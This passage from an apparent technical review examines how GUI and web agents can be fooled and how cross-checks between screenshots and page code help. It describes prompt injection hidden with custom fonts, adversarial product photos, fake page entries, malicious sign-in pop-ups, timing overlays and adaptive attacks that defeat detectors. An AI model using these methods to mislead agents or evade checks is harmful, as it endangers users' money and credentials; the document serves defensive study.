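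vWitness needs the website's cooperation and a predictable page, so it can't handle third-party advertisements or videos. A shopping agent normally has no server specification to consult. It could still borrow the method by taking the price from the DOM as the expected text and testing whether the screen shows it. A match would mean that the DOM and the pixels agree, not that the price is true. The shop's server decides what the customer pays, and a dishonest shop can display $48 in both places and charge $480.

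### When the page and its source differ

Many honest pages show something different from what their DOM contains, and attackers can use the same features.

| Feature | On the screen | In the DOM | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas, an area that scripts draw on | Text and graphics | Often only an empty drawing area | To keep a price out of a DOM check |
| Text in an image | The words in the picture | An image reference and perhaps a description | To put a false price where OCR will read it |
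| Overlay | The top layer | Both layers | To cover a genuine button or price |
| Custom font | The shapes that the font assigns to characters | The original characters | To show people one text and give programs another |
| Live update | The latest value | The value at the moment of capture | To change the page between two readings |

Many sites use custom fonts for icons, so the DOM may contain an obscure character where the screen shows a shopping basket. This is usually harmless, but the security company LayerX built a page that misuses it. The DOM contained harmless fan fiction about a video game and a block of apparent gibberish. The page's styling hid the story from human visitors, and a custom font displayed the gibberish as readable instructions. A visitor who followed them would have given an attacker control of their computer.

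In December 2025, LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, whether the page was safe, and none of them detected the danger. Microsoft fixed the problem. Google gave the report a high priority but closed it in January 2026 because the attack depended too much on persuading the user. Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI were among those that declined to treat it as a security flaw in their products.

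LayerX tested the technique on one page, with assistants that read the page's code without displaying it. That test is much narrower than its claim that the technique can compromise every AI system on the market. An agent that works from screenshots would see the dangerous instructions, and one that also had the DOM could notice that the text in the screenshot differs from the text in the DOM. The experiment is better evidence against relying on a DOM check alone, since a dishonest page could use a similar font to show a price of $480 while the DOM contained $48.

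LayerX recommends a method it calls "render-and-diff", in which a program extracts the text from the DOM, reads the text from an image of the page displayed with its fonts, and checks whether the two differ significantly. LayerX also suggests looking for hidden text, such as letters smaller than 5 pixels or in the same colour as the background, and inspecting the font file for characters with the wrong shapes. It gives no figures for how many attacks these checks would catch or how many ordinary pages they would flag.

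Comparing whole pages would probably cause many false alarms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, found 225 elements on 38 live websites whose text in the DOM differed from the text on the screen. Most were harmless descriptions, such as a screen-reader label worded differently from the visible button. The researchers also cite a study of Android screens in which 10.6% of the entries in the interface record had no valid counterpart on the screen. Comparing only the text the action depends on, such as the selected product's name and price, avoids most of these irrelevant differences.

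Timing accounted for 65 of the 225 differences. The researchers captured the DOM, waited, and then took a screenshot, and in between a clock, counter or share price had changed. Agents often capture the two in the same way. A checker can reduce these false alarms by taking both readings again, as close together as possible, before treating a difference as suspicious.

### Which source agents trust

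A model that receives both a screenshot and the DOM may not detect conflicts between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 120 screenshots of real web pages, leaving each screenshot unaltered but changing one piece of text in the DOM. In one case, the screen showed "Reservations" while the DOM contained "Budget Truck", and the model's task was to identify which of the two was on the screen.

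The seven models tested answered correctly 85% to 93% of the time when they received only the picture. When they also received the altered DOM, they gave the DOM's answer in 41% to 79% of cases. The rate was 55% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested in June 2026. Two people who received the same conflicting information on 120 cases, a third of which came from this set, followed the false record only 3% of the time.

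Even when a model had answered correctly from the picture alone, it switched to the DOM's answer 30% to 75% of the time, so failure to read the picture can't explain all the errors. When the researchers blanked out the false text in one open model's input, 63% of its wrong answers reverted to what the screen showed. Blanking out the same amount of random text changed only 3% of them.

The effect also occurred on unaltered pages. In 42 cases from 11 live websites where the DOM held an outdated value, four open models gave that value 38% to 88% of the time. The models rarely made this mistake when the DOM contained a description rather than an older version of the same text. Most of them also answered from the picture rather than the record when asked whether something on a phone screen was an icon, an image or a switch.

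When the screenshot and the DOM conflict, the model uses one without reporting the conflict, and often it uses the wrong one. To expose these conflicts, a cross-check has to read the screenshot and the DOM separately so that a program can compare the results.

The way an agent selects its target also affects how often wrong labels mislead it. Zhang and colleagues swapped the labels of two elements in the written list but left the screen and all positions unchanged. When one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, had to choose an element by its number in the list, it clicked the wrongly labelled one in 90% of cases on Android screens. When it had to give coordinates, the rate was 11%, although it also missed its target in 43% of cases when the list and screen agreed. When the list contained an element that wasn't on the screen, the model giving coordinates still clicked at the element's supposed position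 84% of the time.

The researchers then compared three remedies for swapped labels on simple web tasks, using four open models. The first was an instruction to trust the picture. The second cropped the screenshot around the proposed target, had the model check whether the crop showed the right thing, and refused the click if it didn't. The third used the same check but, if it failed, searched the other elements for a match instead of refusing the click.

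| Remedy | Clicks on the wrongly labelled element | Wrong or refused actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% to 98% | 96% to 100% |
| Instruction to trust the picture | 92% to 97% | 95% to 100% |
| Check the crop, then refuse | 22% to 38% | 96% to 100% |
| Check the crop, then search | 28% to 43% | 56% to 75% |

The instruction had worked well when GPT-5.4 only had to answer questions, but it barely changed what the open models clicked. An agent that must name a list entry has to use the corrupted list, whatever it believes about the screen. Refusing to act prevented most of the wrong clicks but left the tasks unfinished. It also stopped legitimate actions, raising the error rate on unaltered web pages from at most 1% to 6–10%, and on Android to as much as 48%.

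Searching for a better match completed some of the tasks but added about two model queries per action. On crowded Android screens it needed 3.3 to 5.5 queries, and the agents still clicked the wrongly labelled element in 55% to 77% of cases. Neither crop check is deterministic, because a vision model decides what the crop shows. Both also depend on the screenshot being accurate, as it was throughout these tests, so an attacker who alters it could mislead them. A fixed comparison between the DOM's label and text read from the crop would stop the click whenever the two differed, without treating either source as the truth.

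## Why two readers can make the same mistake

In engineering, a *common-mode failure* occurs when one cause makes two supposedly separate components fail together. Two readers of a screen can fail together because they learned from similar data, they received the same altered screenshot, or the page itself is false. Both can also accept a convincing fake, and an attacker who knows about the check can try to fool both at once.

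### The probability that both readers are wrong

If the first reader misreads a proportion *p*₁ of screens and the checker misreads a proportion *p*₂, the probability that both misread the same screen is

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the probability that both readers err if their errors are independent. The rest of the formula adjusts it for ρ, the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one reader's error makes the other's no more or less likely, and 1 if they misread exactly the same screens.

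Suppose each reader misreads 10% of screens. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of screens. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%, which is the same 1% plus 4.5% from the correlation (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). The second reader is then wrong on 55% of the screens that the first misreads, although it misreads only 10% of all screens.

The check misses a mistake only when both readers give the same wrong answer. At a ρ of 0.5, both readers are wrong on 5.5% of payments. If they produce the same false amount in a fifth of those cases, 1.1% of payments go wrong undetected, and the check stops the other 4.4%. With a yes-or-no question, the full 5.5% gets through because two wrong answers always match.

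Two readers that have nothing in common can still make correlated errors, because some screens are harder to read than others. Suppose 90% of screens are clear, and each reader misreads 5% of them. The other 10% are cluttered, and each reader misreads 55% of those. Each reader's overall error rate is 10%, so if their errors were independent across all screens, both would be wrong on 1% of them. If their errors are independent only within each group, both are wrong on 3.25% of all screens.

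Knight and Leveson found joint failures of this kind in their 1986 test of N-version programming. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran all the programs on the same million random inputs. The least reliable program failed on fewer than 1% of them. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, and others had made different mistakes that affected the same unusual inputs.

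The experiment shows that developing programs separately is not enough to make their errors independent, even without an attacker. It doesn't give a value of ρ for vision models, which fail for different reasons than hand-written programs do.

### When an attacker chooses the screen

Average error rates describe ordinary screens, but an attacker can supply a screen on which both readers are likely to fail. If the attack is strong enough to fool each reader almost every time, both will usually fail together even if their errors are only weakly correlated.

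Suppose an attack fools one reader on 82 of 100 pages and another reader on 41 of the same pages. The attack fails against the first reader on only 18 pages, so at least 23 of the 41 pages must fool both readers, and at most all 41 do. In general, if the attack fools the two readers at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it fools both at a rate of at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of the two rates. These limits hold however correlated the readers' errors are. If the errors in this example were independent, both readers would be fooled on about 34% of pages.

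These two rates come from PriceBlind, the product-photo attack by Qian and Kang, but combining them is only an illustration because they were measured under different protocols. The 82% is for the shopping agent Mobile-Agent-v2, whose model the attackers could inspect. The 41% is for GPT-4o in a simpler test, in which the model answered a single question about where to click. The two figures don't show how many pages would have fooled both models.

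If the rates did apply to the same pages, two fooled readers would make the same mistake, because the attack succeeds when a model chooses the attacker's expensive item.

### Shared encoders and training data

Developers often build vision-language models by combining an existing image encoder with an existing language model. Two products may contain the same encoder, or encoders trained on largely the same web images. An image altered to exploit a weakness in one model may then work on the other.

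PriceBlind provides some evidence that two models can make the same mistake. Its altered photos targeted models that use CLIP, a widely reused family of encoders. In a preliminary test, the attack still often worked on models with other encoders, though its success rate fell from 82% to 52% for EVA-CLIP (a close relative of CLIP), 45% for SigLIP and 39% for InternViT.

The attack also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers couldn't see. Photos computed to fool two open models at once succeeded in 41% of scenarios with GPT-4o, 39% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded. Photos computed using only one of the open models succeeded in 9% to 13% of scenarios, less often than printing "Best Deal" on the picture, which worked in 13% to 19%. An image made to fool two known models therefore seems more likely to fool a third than an image made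 to fool only one.

A much larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), points the other way. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 open models with image jailbreaks, which are pictures computed to make a model answer harmful requests. Every picture worked on the model it was computed for but had little or no effect on others, including models that used the same encoder or the same language model. Pictures computed to work on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on other models.

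Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between near-copies. In one case, they trained several models from the same starting point, with the same encoder and language model, and gave some of them additional data. A picture computed to attack one model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model it targeted. But a picture didn't transfer to a model that had the same starting point but went through a different sequence of training stages.

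The attacks' goals may explain much of the difference. An image jailbreak has to make a model write detailed answers to many different requests. PriceBlind only has to change the model's choice between two items whose positions the attacker already knows, which probably takes a much smaller shift in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues also stress that they don't rule out transferable attacks.

| Study | What the altered image had to achieve | Success on the attacked models | Success on other models |
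|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Kang | Selection of the expensive item of two | 79% to 82% | 35% to 52% |
| Han and colleagues | A click on the attacker's item | 85% to 96% | 81% to 94% for close relatives, 5% to 24% for unrelated designs |
| Ran and Zhao | A click on an element the attacker chose | 45% to 63% | 3% to 9% |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Answers to harmful requests | Every model | Little or none, except for near-copies |

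Models can also make the same mistakes without any attack. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared wrong answers across large collections of language models. Two models from Meta's Llama family, one based on a version of the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of their shared errors, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A more accurate checker may therefore make fewer errors overall but share a larger proportion of them with the first reader.

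*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. These values shouldn't be used as ρ in the formula above, because part of the correlation comes from scoring the models against the same outcomes. The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.7, although neither has misread anything. Both studies tested answers to text questions, so they are only indirect evidence about reading screens.

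One remedy is to choose a checker from a different model family rather than a newer version of the first reader, because Han and colleagues' images transferred well between closely related models. But a different brand name is weak evidence of a different design, since commercial developers rarely disclose which encoder or training data they used. A designer can instead run both models on the same altered screens and count how often both fail. If no joint failures occur in 300 independent trials, the true rate is probably below 1%, since the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. That result would apply only to the attacks tested.

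### One corrupted input for both readers

Two unrelated models can accurately read the same false picture, as with the swapped buttons or the shrunken image files, so choosing more varied models doesn't help in these cases.

The shared input can also be text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack on web agents that read a summary of the page, in which each button or link has an identifier. The attacker posts a product review containing text that looks like another entry in the summary. Many agents number elements in the order they appear, so the attacker can predict the identifier of the control they want clicked and put it in the fake entry with a harmless description. The model selects that identifier based on the false description. The agent's software then looks up the identifier in its own list, which is still correct, and clicks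 the control the attacker chose.

This attack changes which element the model matches to each identifier, but leaves the existing elements in the DOM and the agent's internal list unchanged. A second model given the same summary would probably approve the click. A program could catch the error by looking up the identifier in the browser before the click and comparing the real element's label with the label the model gave for its target. If the model gave "Next reviews" and the identifier belongs to "Buy now", the program stops the click.

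The remedy in both cases is a checker that takes its own screenshot or reads the browser directly. It has to capture the page before the point where the corruption happens. A second screenshot helps if a malicious tool alters images on their way to the model, but not if malware changes what the operating system displays to every program. vWitness avoids that problem by running beneath the operating system, which few agent developers could easily arrange.

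Separate capture routes also protect only against errors in the input, not against asking the wrong question. If the agent asks both readers for "the amount due" on an invoice that the user has already paid, both will return the same irrelevant figure, even from independent captures.

### One edit that changes both the screenshot and the accessibility tree

A browser produces both a web page's screenshot and its accessibility tree from the DOM, so someone who can edit the DOM can change both at once, and the two will agree. Checking the screenshot against the tree can still catch changes made only to the pixels, since those don't affect the tree.

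Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, measured how well such edits worked. Their attacker added a small piece of HTML to a live page to make an agent reveal private data, such as a password. On a date-picking page, for instance, the attacker added a box headed "Date Format Error" with an email field and a "Verify Account" button. The box appeared in the picture, and its field and button appeared in the tree with proper labels.

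The researchers used Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, as both the agent and the attacker. They ran 125 simple web tasks eight times under each of four conditions. The attacker always prepared the same kind of edit, but the researchers chose which of the agent's sources contained it.

| What the agent received | Tasks completed safely | Private data revealed |
|---|---|---|
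| True screenshot and true tree | 36.9% | Not applicable |
| True screenshot, altered tree | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Altered screenshot, true tree | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Altered screenshot and altered tree | 15.8% | 35.7% |

The unaltered tree gave the agent almost no protection from an altered screenshot. Changing the tree as well raised the attacker's success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Liu and colleagues suggest that visual attacks worked better because safety training has focused on text.

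The second change would matter much more against a cross-check. A program comparing the two sources could have detected a box that appeared in only one of them, but it would have found no difference once both were altered. The study didn't include such a program, so this is inferred from how the attack works, not measured. The agent was also weak, completing little more than a third of the tasks without any attack.

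To counter such attacks, Liu and colleagues trained the agent to keep to its task. They first had a smaller, 12-billion-parameter Gemma model imitate successful runs by the larger one. They then trained it on attacked pages paired with reasoning that focused on the task and never mentioned the attack. Another model, which could see both the clean and attacked versions of each page, had written this reasoning. Finally, copies of the small model played the agent and the attacker against each other, and both roles improved.

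On a separate set of 100 more realistic tasks, the training reduced the attacker's success rate from 41.2% to 21.4% and raised task completion from 6.2% to 10.2%. A security prompt alone reduced the attacker's success rate to 8.2%, but completion fell to 3.1% because the agent often avoided acting. With both the training and the prompt, the attacker succeeded in 7.2% of tasks and the agent completed 8.2%. The training covered only attempts to obtain private data. It improved a single reader but did not add a second source of evidence.

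A better cross-check uses a source that the page's author can't edit. The browser tracks which website supplied each part of a page, and the user may have an earlier invoice or a list of approved payees. A payment program can compare the account number on the screen with the one on that list. This comparison fails for anything the user hasn't recorded, such as a new supplier's account. The shop is usually the only authority on a product's price, so an agent can't verify that price elsewhere.

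This attack also requires more control over the page than a pixel attack does. The attacker has to own the page, compromise it, or find a way to insert code, which an ordinary seller with one uploaded photo can't do.

### Fakes that any competent reader would accept

Some attacks work even when the model reads the screen correctly. A notice that a session has expired, with a "Sign in" button, looks the same whether the button leads to the real site or an attacker's copy. A more accurate vision model still has no visible reason to reject the notice.

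*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tested notices of this kind on imitation pages based on ten websites. The researchers wrote six pop-ups, including human-verification checks, sign-in requests and an offer of a price-comparison extension. They paired each with three harmful outcomes: downloading a file, typing into a fake sign-in page, or granting permission on an attacker's page. The button's destination was in the HTML but not in the screenshot.

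Without a defence, agents using the open model Qwen3-VL-8B reached the harmful outcome in 89.3% of runs when they had a list of page elements and in 92.0% when they had only screenshots. The researchers then refined the pop-ups to get past various defences and gave the resulting pages, unchanged, to agents built on two other open models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%, depending on the model and the type of agent.

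That is far more transfer than image jailbreaks or most altered photos achieved. The likely reason is that these pages rely on abilities any useful agent has, such as reading a notice and finding its button, rather than on a peculiarity of one model. The main exception fits this explanation. The browser-extension pop-up succeeded in only 33.3% of screenshot-only runs with Muse Glimmer, which usually pressed a key instead of clicking the button but showed no sign of recognising the fake.

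One of the study's defences shows how little information a reader has to judge by. The researchers retrained WARD, a detector of malicious pages, on their own attack pages. It then stopped every attack, but it also raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the other, compared with 1.1% before. These pop-ups had the same design as the attacks but contained legitimate notices. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups with that design, not to distinguish legitimate ones from fakes.

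The remedy is to check something the fake can't imitate, such as a link's destination. A program can read the destination from the DOM before the agent clicks and block the click if the link leads to a program file or an unfamiliar website. Checking whether the action serves the user's task can also help. DeAction, a guard that does this, lowered the attack's success rate to 60.9% for the screenshot-only agent, mostly by rejecting notifications and browser extensions that the task didn't need.

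Both checks have gaps. Legitimate sign-in and payment pages often belong to a different company from the shop, so an unfamiliar destination isn't proof of an attack. A link can also lead to a harmless page that sends the browser elsewhere, as in the longer versions of the fake cookie notice. Many tasks involve signing in, so a false sign-in request is harder to reject as irrelevant than an offer of a browser extension.

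### Attacks designed to make both readers agree

An attacker who knows about a cross-check can design an attack to lead both readers to the same false answer.

In 2017, Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed *feature squeezing*, a defence for image classifiers. It runs a classifier on an image and again on a simplified copy, for example one with fewer colours or some blurring, and treats the image as an attack if the two results differ too much. The method worked well against existing attacks because simplifying an image removes the effect of many small, carefully chosen changes. Later that year, Warren He and colleagues showed that attackers who took the simplification into account could create images that produced the same wrong result both times, so the comparison did not detect them.

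Adding a second model as a checker may not make an attack much harder if the attacker has full access to both models. Schaeffer and colleagues needed about as many steps to compute a picture that fooled eight vision-language models as one that fooled a single model. However, their pictures filled the whole image, and a seller who controls one small photo has less room to fool several models at once.

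Attackers can also adapt without access to a model's internals. In the pop-up benchmark, the researchers had a language model revise each page after seeing how the defence responded, for at most ten attempts. It could change the notice's wording and background but not its purpose. The attacks' success rate against SnapGuard, the screenshot detector that measures variation in edge sharpness, rose from 24.3% to 78.3% for screenshot-only agents. Against DeAction, it rose from 60.9% to 88.3%. SnapGuard had done well at first almost entirely because the original pages had plain borders and empty areas, which lowered its measurement enough to trigger the alarm. Neither defence compared two independent readings, but the results show that testing only fixed attacks can greatly overstate protection.

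Keeping the checker secret makes it harder to optimise against. In the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, even pictures that fooled eight models failed on models the attacker hadn't included. But secrecy gives weak protection if the secret model is a slightly modified public one. When the researchers attacked eight near-copies of a target, the resulting picture worked almost as well on the target, except where the target had gone through different training stages. The system should also avoid telling a page why it stopped an action, since the reason helps an attacker improve the next attempt. An attacker with a copy of the same defence can still practise in private and reuse what works.

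Designers can make the check less predictable by changing the image or the labels at random. Han and colleagues tried both against their altered product photos. Both weakened the attack but made the agents much worse at their tasks. Strong random noise reduced the attack's success from 91.9% to 45.7%, but the agents completed only 58.5% of the tasks they had completed without it. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the short labels on page elements with new random codes at every step. The attack's success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 15.9% because the models couldn't use the codes reliably. The photos also hadn't been designed to work against random codes, so an attacker who expected the codes might succeed more often.

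Information that the attacker has no permission to change is a more dependable obstacle. A seller who controls only one product photo cannot change the price stored as text elsewhere on the page, however much they optimise the photo.

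## Delay, money, false alarms and coverage

A check that catches most attacks may still be impractical if it doubles the time every task takes or keeps stopping legitimate tasks. The delay depends mainly on whether the two readers can run at the same time.

### Delay per action

A review can't start until the first reader has answered. If the first reader takes *t*₁ seconds and the checker takes *t*₂, a task with *n* actions spends this long waiting for the models:

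*n* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

In a blind re-reading, both models can work at once. Each action waits only for the slower model and then for the comparison, which takes *t*₃:

*n* × (max(*t*₁, *t*₂) + *t*₃)

Suppose a task has 30 actions, each model takes 6 seconds per action, and the comparison takes almost no time. The agent waits 3 minutes with no check, 6 minutes with a review and 3 minutes with a blind re-reading. Real response times vary, which makes the blind re-reading somewhat slower. If each model takes 4 seconds half the time and 8 seconds the other half, its average is still 6 seconds, but at least one of the two takes 8 seconds on three actions out of four. The average wait rises to 7 seconds per action, or 3.5 minutes for the task.

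The second formula also assumes that the checker's question can be written before the first reader answers. The system can send "What is the total due?" straight away, but it can't ask what is at the point the agent wants to click until the first reader has chosen that point. CaMeL-NOVA's plan already describes each target, so a blind checker could start searching for it immediately.

The small click-target classifier takes 14 milliseconds per click, which adds only 0.42 seconds to a 30-action task. The researchers measured this on an AMD MI300X, a data-centre processor, and an ordinary laptop would probably be slower. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between a screenshot and the resulting click when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a desktop. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Claude was choosing its next step,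 which is harder than answering a narrow question about the screen. Xu estimates that having a model recheck the screen would add about 5 seconds per step. Anthropic has since released newer models, whose response times may differ.

Model-based checks can be much quicker than that. Wu and colleagues' Supervisor lengthened tasks by only 7.7%, probably because it reads text instead of screenshots and makes one of its four judgements just once per task.

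### The gap between the check and the click

A page can change after the agent reads it but before it clicks, which security researchers call a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem. A slow check makes this more likely because it gives the page more time to change.

Xu measured a gap of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds between screenshot and action on ten OSWorld tasks. Xu assumed that an attacker exploiting this gap could run a program on the same desktop with ordinary user rights. In one attack, the program kept a window hidden until one second after the screenshot, then raised it over the "Place Order" button on a checkout page. Claude had located the button correctly, but its click landed on the attacker's window in all 45 trials. The attack succeeded in 57.8% of trials with GPT-4o and in none with Qwen3.6-plus, because these two models tended to click slightly below the area the window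 covered. An attacker could fix that by moving the window.

A program with those rights could do plenty of harm without an agent. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a weaker attacker who controls only a web page. The same problem can occur without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement may load late and cover the link the agent is about to click.

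Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, and every agent was vulnerable. Seven failed in all 14 cases. The other three select elements through the page's structure instead of by coordinates, so they still clicked the right element when the layout changed. But all ten bought a $700 ticket despite the user's $600 limit. They clicked the right button, but the price had risen from $500 since they read it.

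Phones have the same problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an attack that redirects an Android agent's action during this gap. The attack succeeded on at least 10 of 15 tasks with each of the six agents tested.

A checker's effect on the gap between screenshot and click depends on when it captures the screen. Suppose the first reader takes 6 seconds and a review takes another 5. If the reviewer receives the original screenshot, that screenshot is 11 seconds old when the agent clicks. If the reviewer takes a new screenshot, it can detect changes during the first 6 seconds, and the new screenshot is only 5 seconds old at the click. A blind re-reading that runs alongside the first reader finishes sooner, but its screenshot is 6 seconds old at the click and it can't detect changes made in the meantime.

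### Looking again just before the click

A quick comparison just before the click can close most of the gap. Xu's defence takes a new screenshot and compares it with the one the agent used. It first compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point and cancels the click if the similarity is below 0.92, where 1 means identical. It also cancels if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the square have changed noticeably, or if a new window has a word such as "security" or "alert" in its title. Together, these deterministic checks take less than 0.1 seconds.

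With Claude as the agent, the defence stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen, but 90 of these were banners and dialog boxes that had never redirected a click when the defence was off. In another attack, an invisible layer over the web page sent the order form to the attacker without changing any pixels. The defence missed this layer in 44 of 45 trials, and an unrelated browser animation triggered the only alarm.

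Xu found no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. The trials also used a quiet desktop. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% of the pixels is about 4,100, or a square 64 pixels wide, so an animated advertisement of that size could stop every click on the page. Changing a price from $48 to $480 in ordinary type alters far fewer pixels, so the defence would probably allow the click unless the price was close to the button.

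Jiang and colleagues' defence monitors the page's structure instead of its pixels. From the moment the agent observes the page, the browser records any element that appears, disappears or changes size, and any change to text or to attributes such as link addresses. Just before the agent acts, a program checks this record and, if it contains any change, cancels the action and alerts the user. This took less than 0.05 seconds per action. The researchers ran each of the 14 cases ten times on an example agent from OpenAI, and the defence prevented every failure. A prompt warning the agent about page updates made no difference.

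The monitor should also detect Xu's invisible layer, because adding or activating a layer changes the page's structure, but neither study tested this. It can't detect a desktop window that covers the browser, so an agent that uses both the browser and other programs would need both defences.

The monitor's main weakness is probably false alarms. Many pages constantly refresh advertisements or counters, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such updates can cause needless alerts. They don't report how often this happens, and the rate can't be measured from the test cases because the page was supposed to change in every one. A designer could limit the monitor to the target element and the values the action depends on, such as the price. The program would then also have to query the browser for the top element at the click point, or it would miss a new layer over the target.

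Even a fast check leaves a short gap before the action. Jiang and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.13 seconds with their check. A single change at a random moment in a 10-second cycle has about a 1.3% chance of falling in that gap. They argue that an attacker can't predict when the gap will occur, but a page can detect the pointer arriving over a button, so an agent that moves the pointer there after the check may reveal when the gap occurs. Xu's tests don't address such timing, because every attack began one second after the first screenshot.

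To remove the gap entirely, the browser would have to check the page and click in a single step. Current browsers don't offer this, but Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent attach a condition to a click, such as that the target is still the same element with the same text. The browser would refuse the click if the condition no longer held.

Until they do, the slow check should come first and the quick comparison last. If the comparison finds a relevant change, the agent can repeat the slow check. At 0.1 seconds each, the comparisons add 3 seconds to a 30-action task.

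### Tokens and model fees

Foerster and colleagues measured the cost of their checkers in *tokens*, the small units of text or image data that models process and providers charge for. They used the same 17 tasks as for false alarms, again with up to five attempts at each. The table gives total tokens relative to UI-TARS working as an ordinary agent with no defence.

| Arrangement | Tokens, relative to no defence | Paid model fees for 17 tasks |
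|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | Not priced |
| Isolation alone (CaMeL-NOVA) | 1.88 | $5.40 |
| Isolation and the DOM check | 4.99 | $11.57 |
| Isolation and the consensus check | 6.57 | $18.37 |

The paid models cost about $1.08 per task with the consensus check, compared with $0.32 for isolation alone. These fees leave out hardware and electricity for the locally run UI-TARS, which the researchers didn't price. The undefended agent therefore wasn't free, and we can't tell from the fees how many times more expensive the defended versions were overall.

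The DOM checker, Claude Haiku 4.5, added $6.17, nearly as much as the $6.80 for the GPT-5 reviewer. Haiku is the cheaper model, but it read 5.4 million tokens of page records and instructions, more than the isolated agent used in total. Foerster and colleagues say the checkers needed very detailed instructions to tell genuine advertising banners from fake ones. Sending the DOM checker only the element under the pointer and its surroundings would cost less, but might leave out the label that identifies an advertisement.

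Part of the increase may come from retries. Foerster and colleagues mention the five attempts only for the defended versions, and UI-TARS had already completed all 17 tasks on its own. If the figure for the undefended agent covers a single attempt per task, the ratios overstate how much the checks themselves add.

Isolation can cost much more than the checkers do. Foerster and colleagues also tested Fides, a similar system whose planner writes one step at a time. The planner receives the full history with each step, but with the values from the screen hidden. Without either checker, Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and cost $76.07. On a larger set of 60 tasks, it completed 40, only one more than CaMeL-NOVA.

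Small classifiers and fixed rules avoid these fees, but someone has to pay for the upkeep of their stored examples and extraction rules.

### False alarms over a whole task

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one check can be high for a task with many checks. If each check stops a legitimate action with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

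1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If each check has a 2% false-alarm rate, about 55% of legitimate tasks with 40 checks will have at least one false alarm, and those tasks will fail if every alarm ends the run. To keep the share below 5%, the rate per check could be at most about 0.13%. The click-target classifier wrongly blocked 11.2% of correct clicks on professional software, and at that rate more than 99% of tasks with 40 checks would stop.

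False alarms aren't usually independent, because one awkward page may trigger several. Suppose all the false alarms occur in one task out of ten, where each check has a 20% chance of raising one. The average rate is still 2%, but only about 10% of tasks stop. Designers therefore have to measure false alarms over complete tasks as well as single actions.

The response to an alarm matters as much as its frequency. At a 2% false-alarm rate, a task with 40 checks averages 0.8 false alarms. That may be acceptable for a long task if the agent only asks the user to choose between two readings each time, but an agent that cancels the task at every alarm is almost useless.

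Most alarms will also be false if attacks are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is under attack, the check catches 90% of attacks, and it wrongly stops 2% of legitimate actions. Out of 100,000 actions:

- 100 are under attack, and the check stops 90 of them.
- 99,900 are legitimate, and the check stops 1,998 of them.

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, are real. A user would see around 22 false alarms for each real one and might learn to dismiss them all, as Willison fears users will do with approval prompts. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 31%.

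The calculation understates the share of useful alarms because it counts only attacks as real problems, while a cross-check also catches ordinary mistakes. If the agent misreads another 1% of screens with no attack involved, and the check catches 90% of those errors too, about a third of the alarms point to a real problem. The attack rate of one in 1,000 is also an assumption, and the true rate will vary greatly between, for example, an office's own software and unfamiliar shopping sites.

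### Checking only consequential actions

An agent can avoid most of the delay and false alarms by checking only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and sent messages. If legitimate tasks each have 40 actions and two are hard to undo, a 2% false-alarm rate per check stops about 4% of tasks, compared with 55% when every action is checked. Two 5-second reviews add 10 seconds per task instead of more than 3 minutes.

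The agent may judge an action's consequences from the same reading that the check is meant to verify. In Ran and Zhao's example, a click intended for a quantity field lands on the checkout button. If the first reader decides which clicks need checking, it will treat this one as a minor edit, and the payment will go through unchecked. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, where the buttons are swapped, the first reader would likewise report a routine "Acknowledge Alert" while the agent reset an administrator's credentials.

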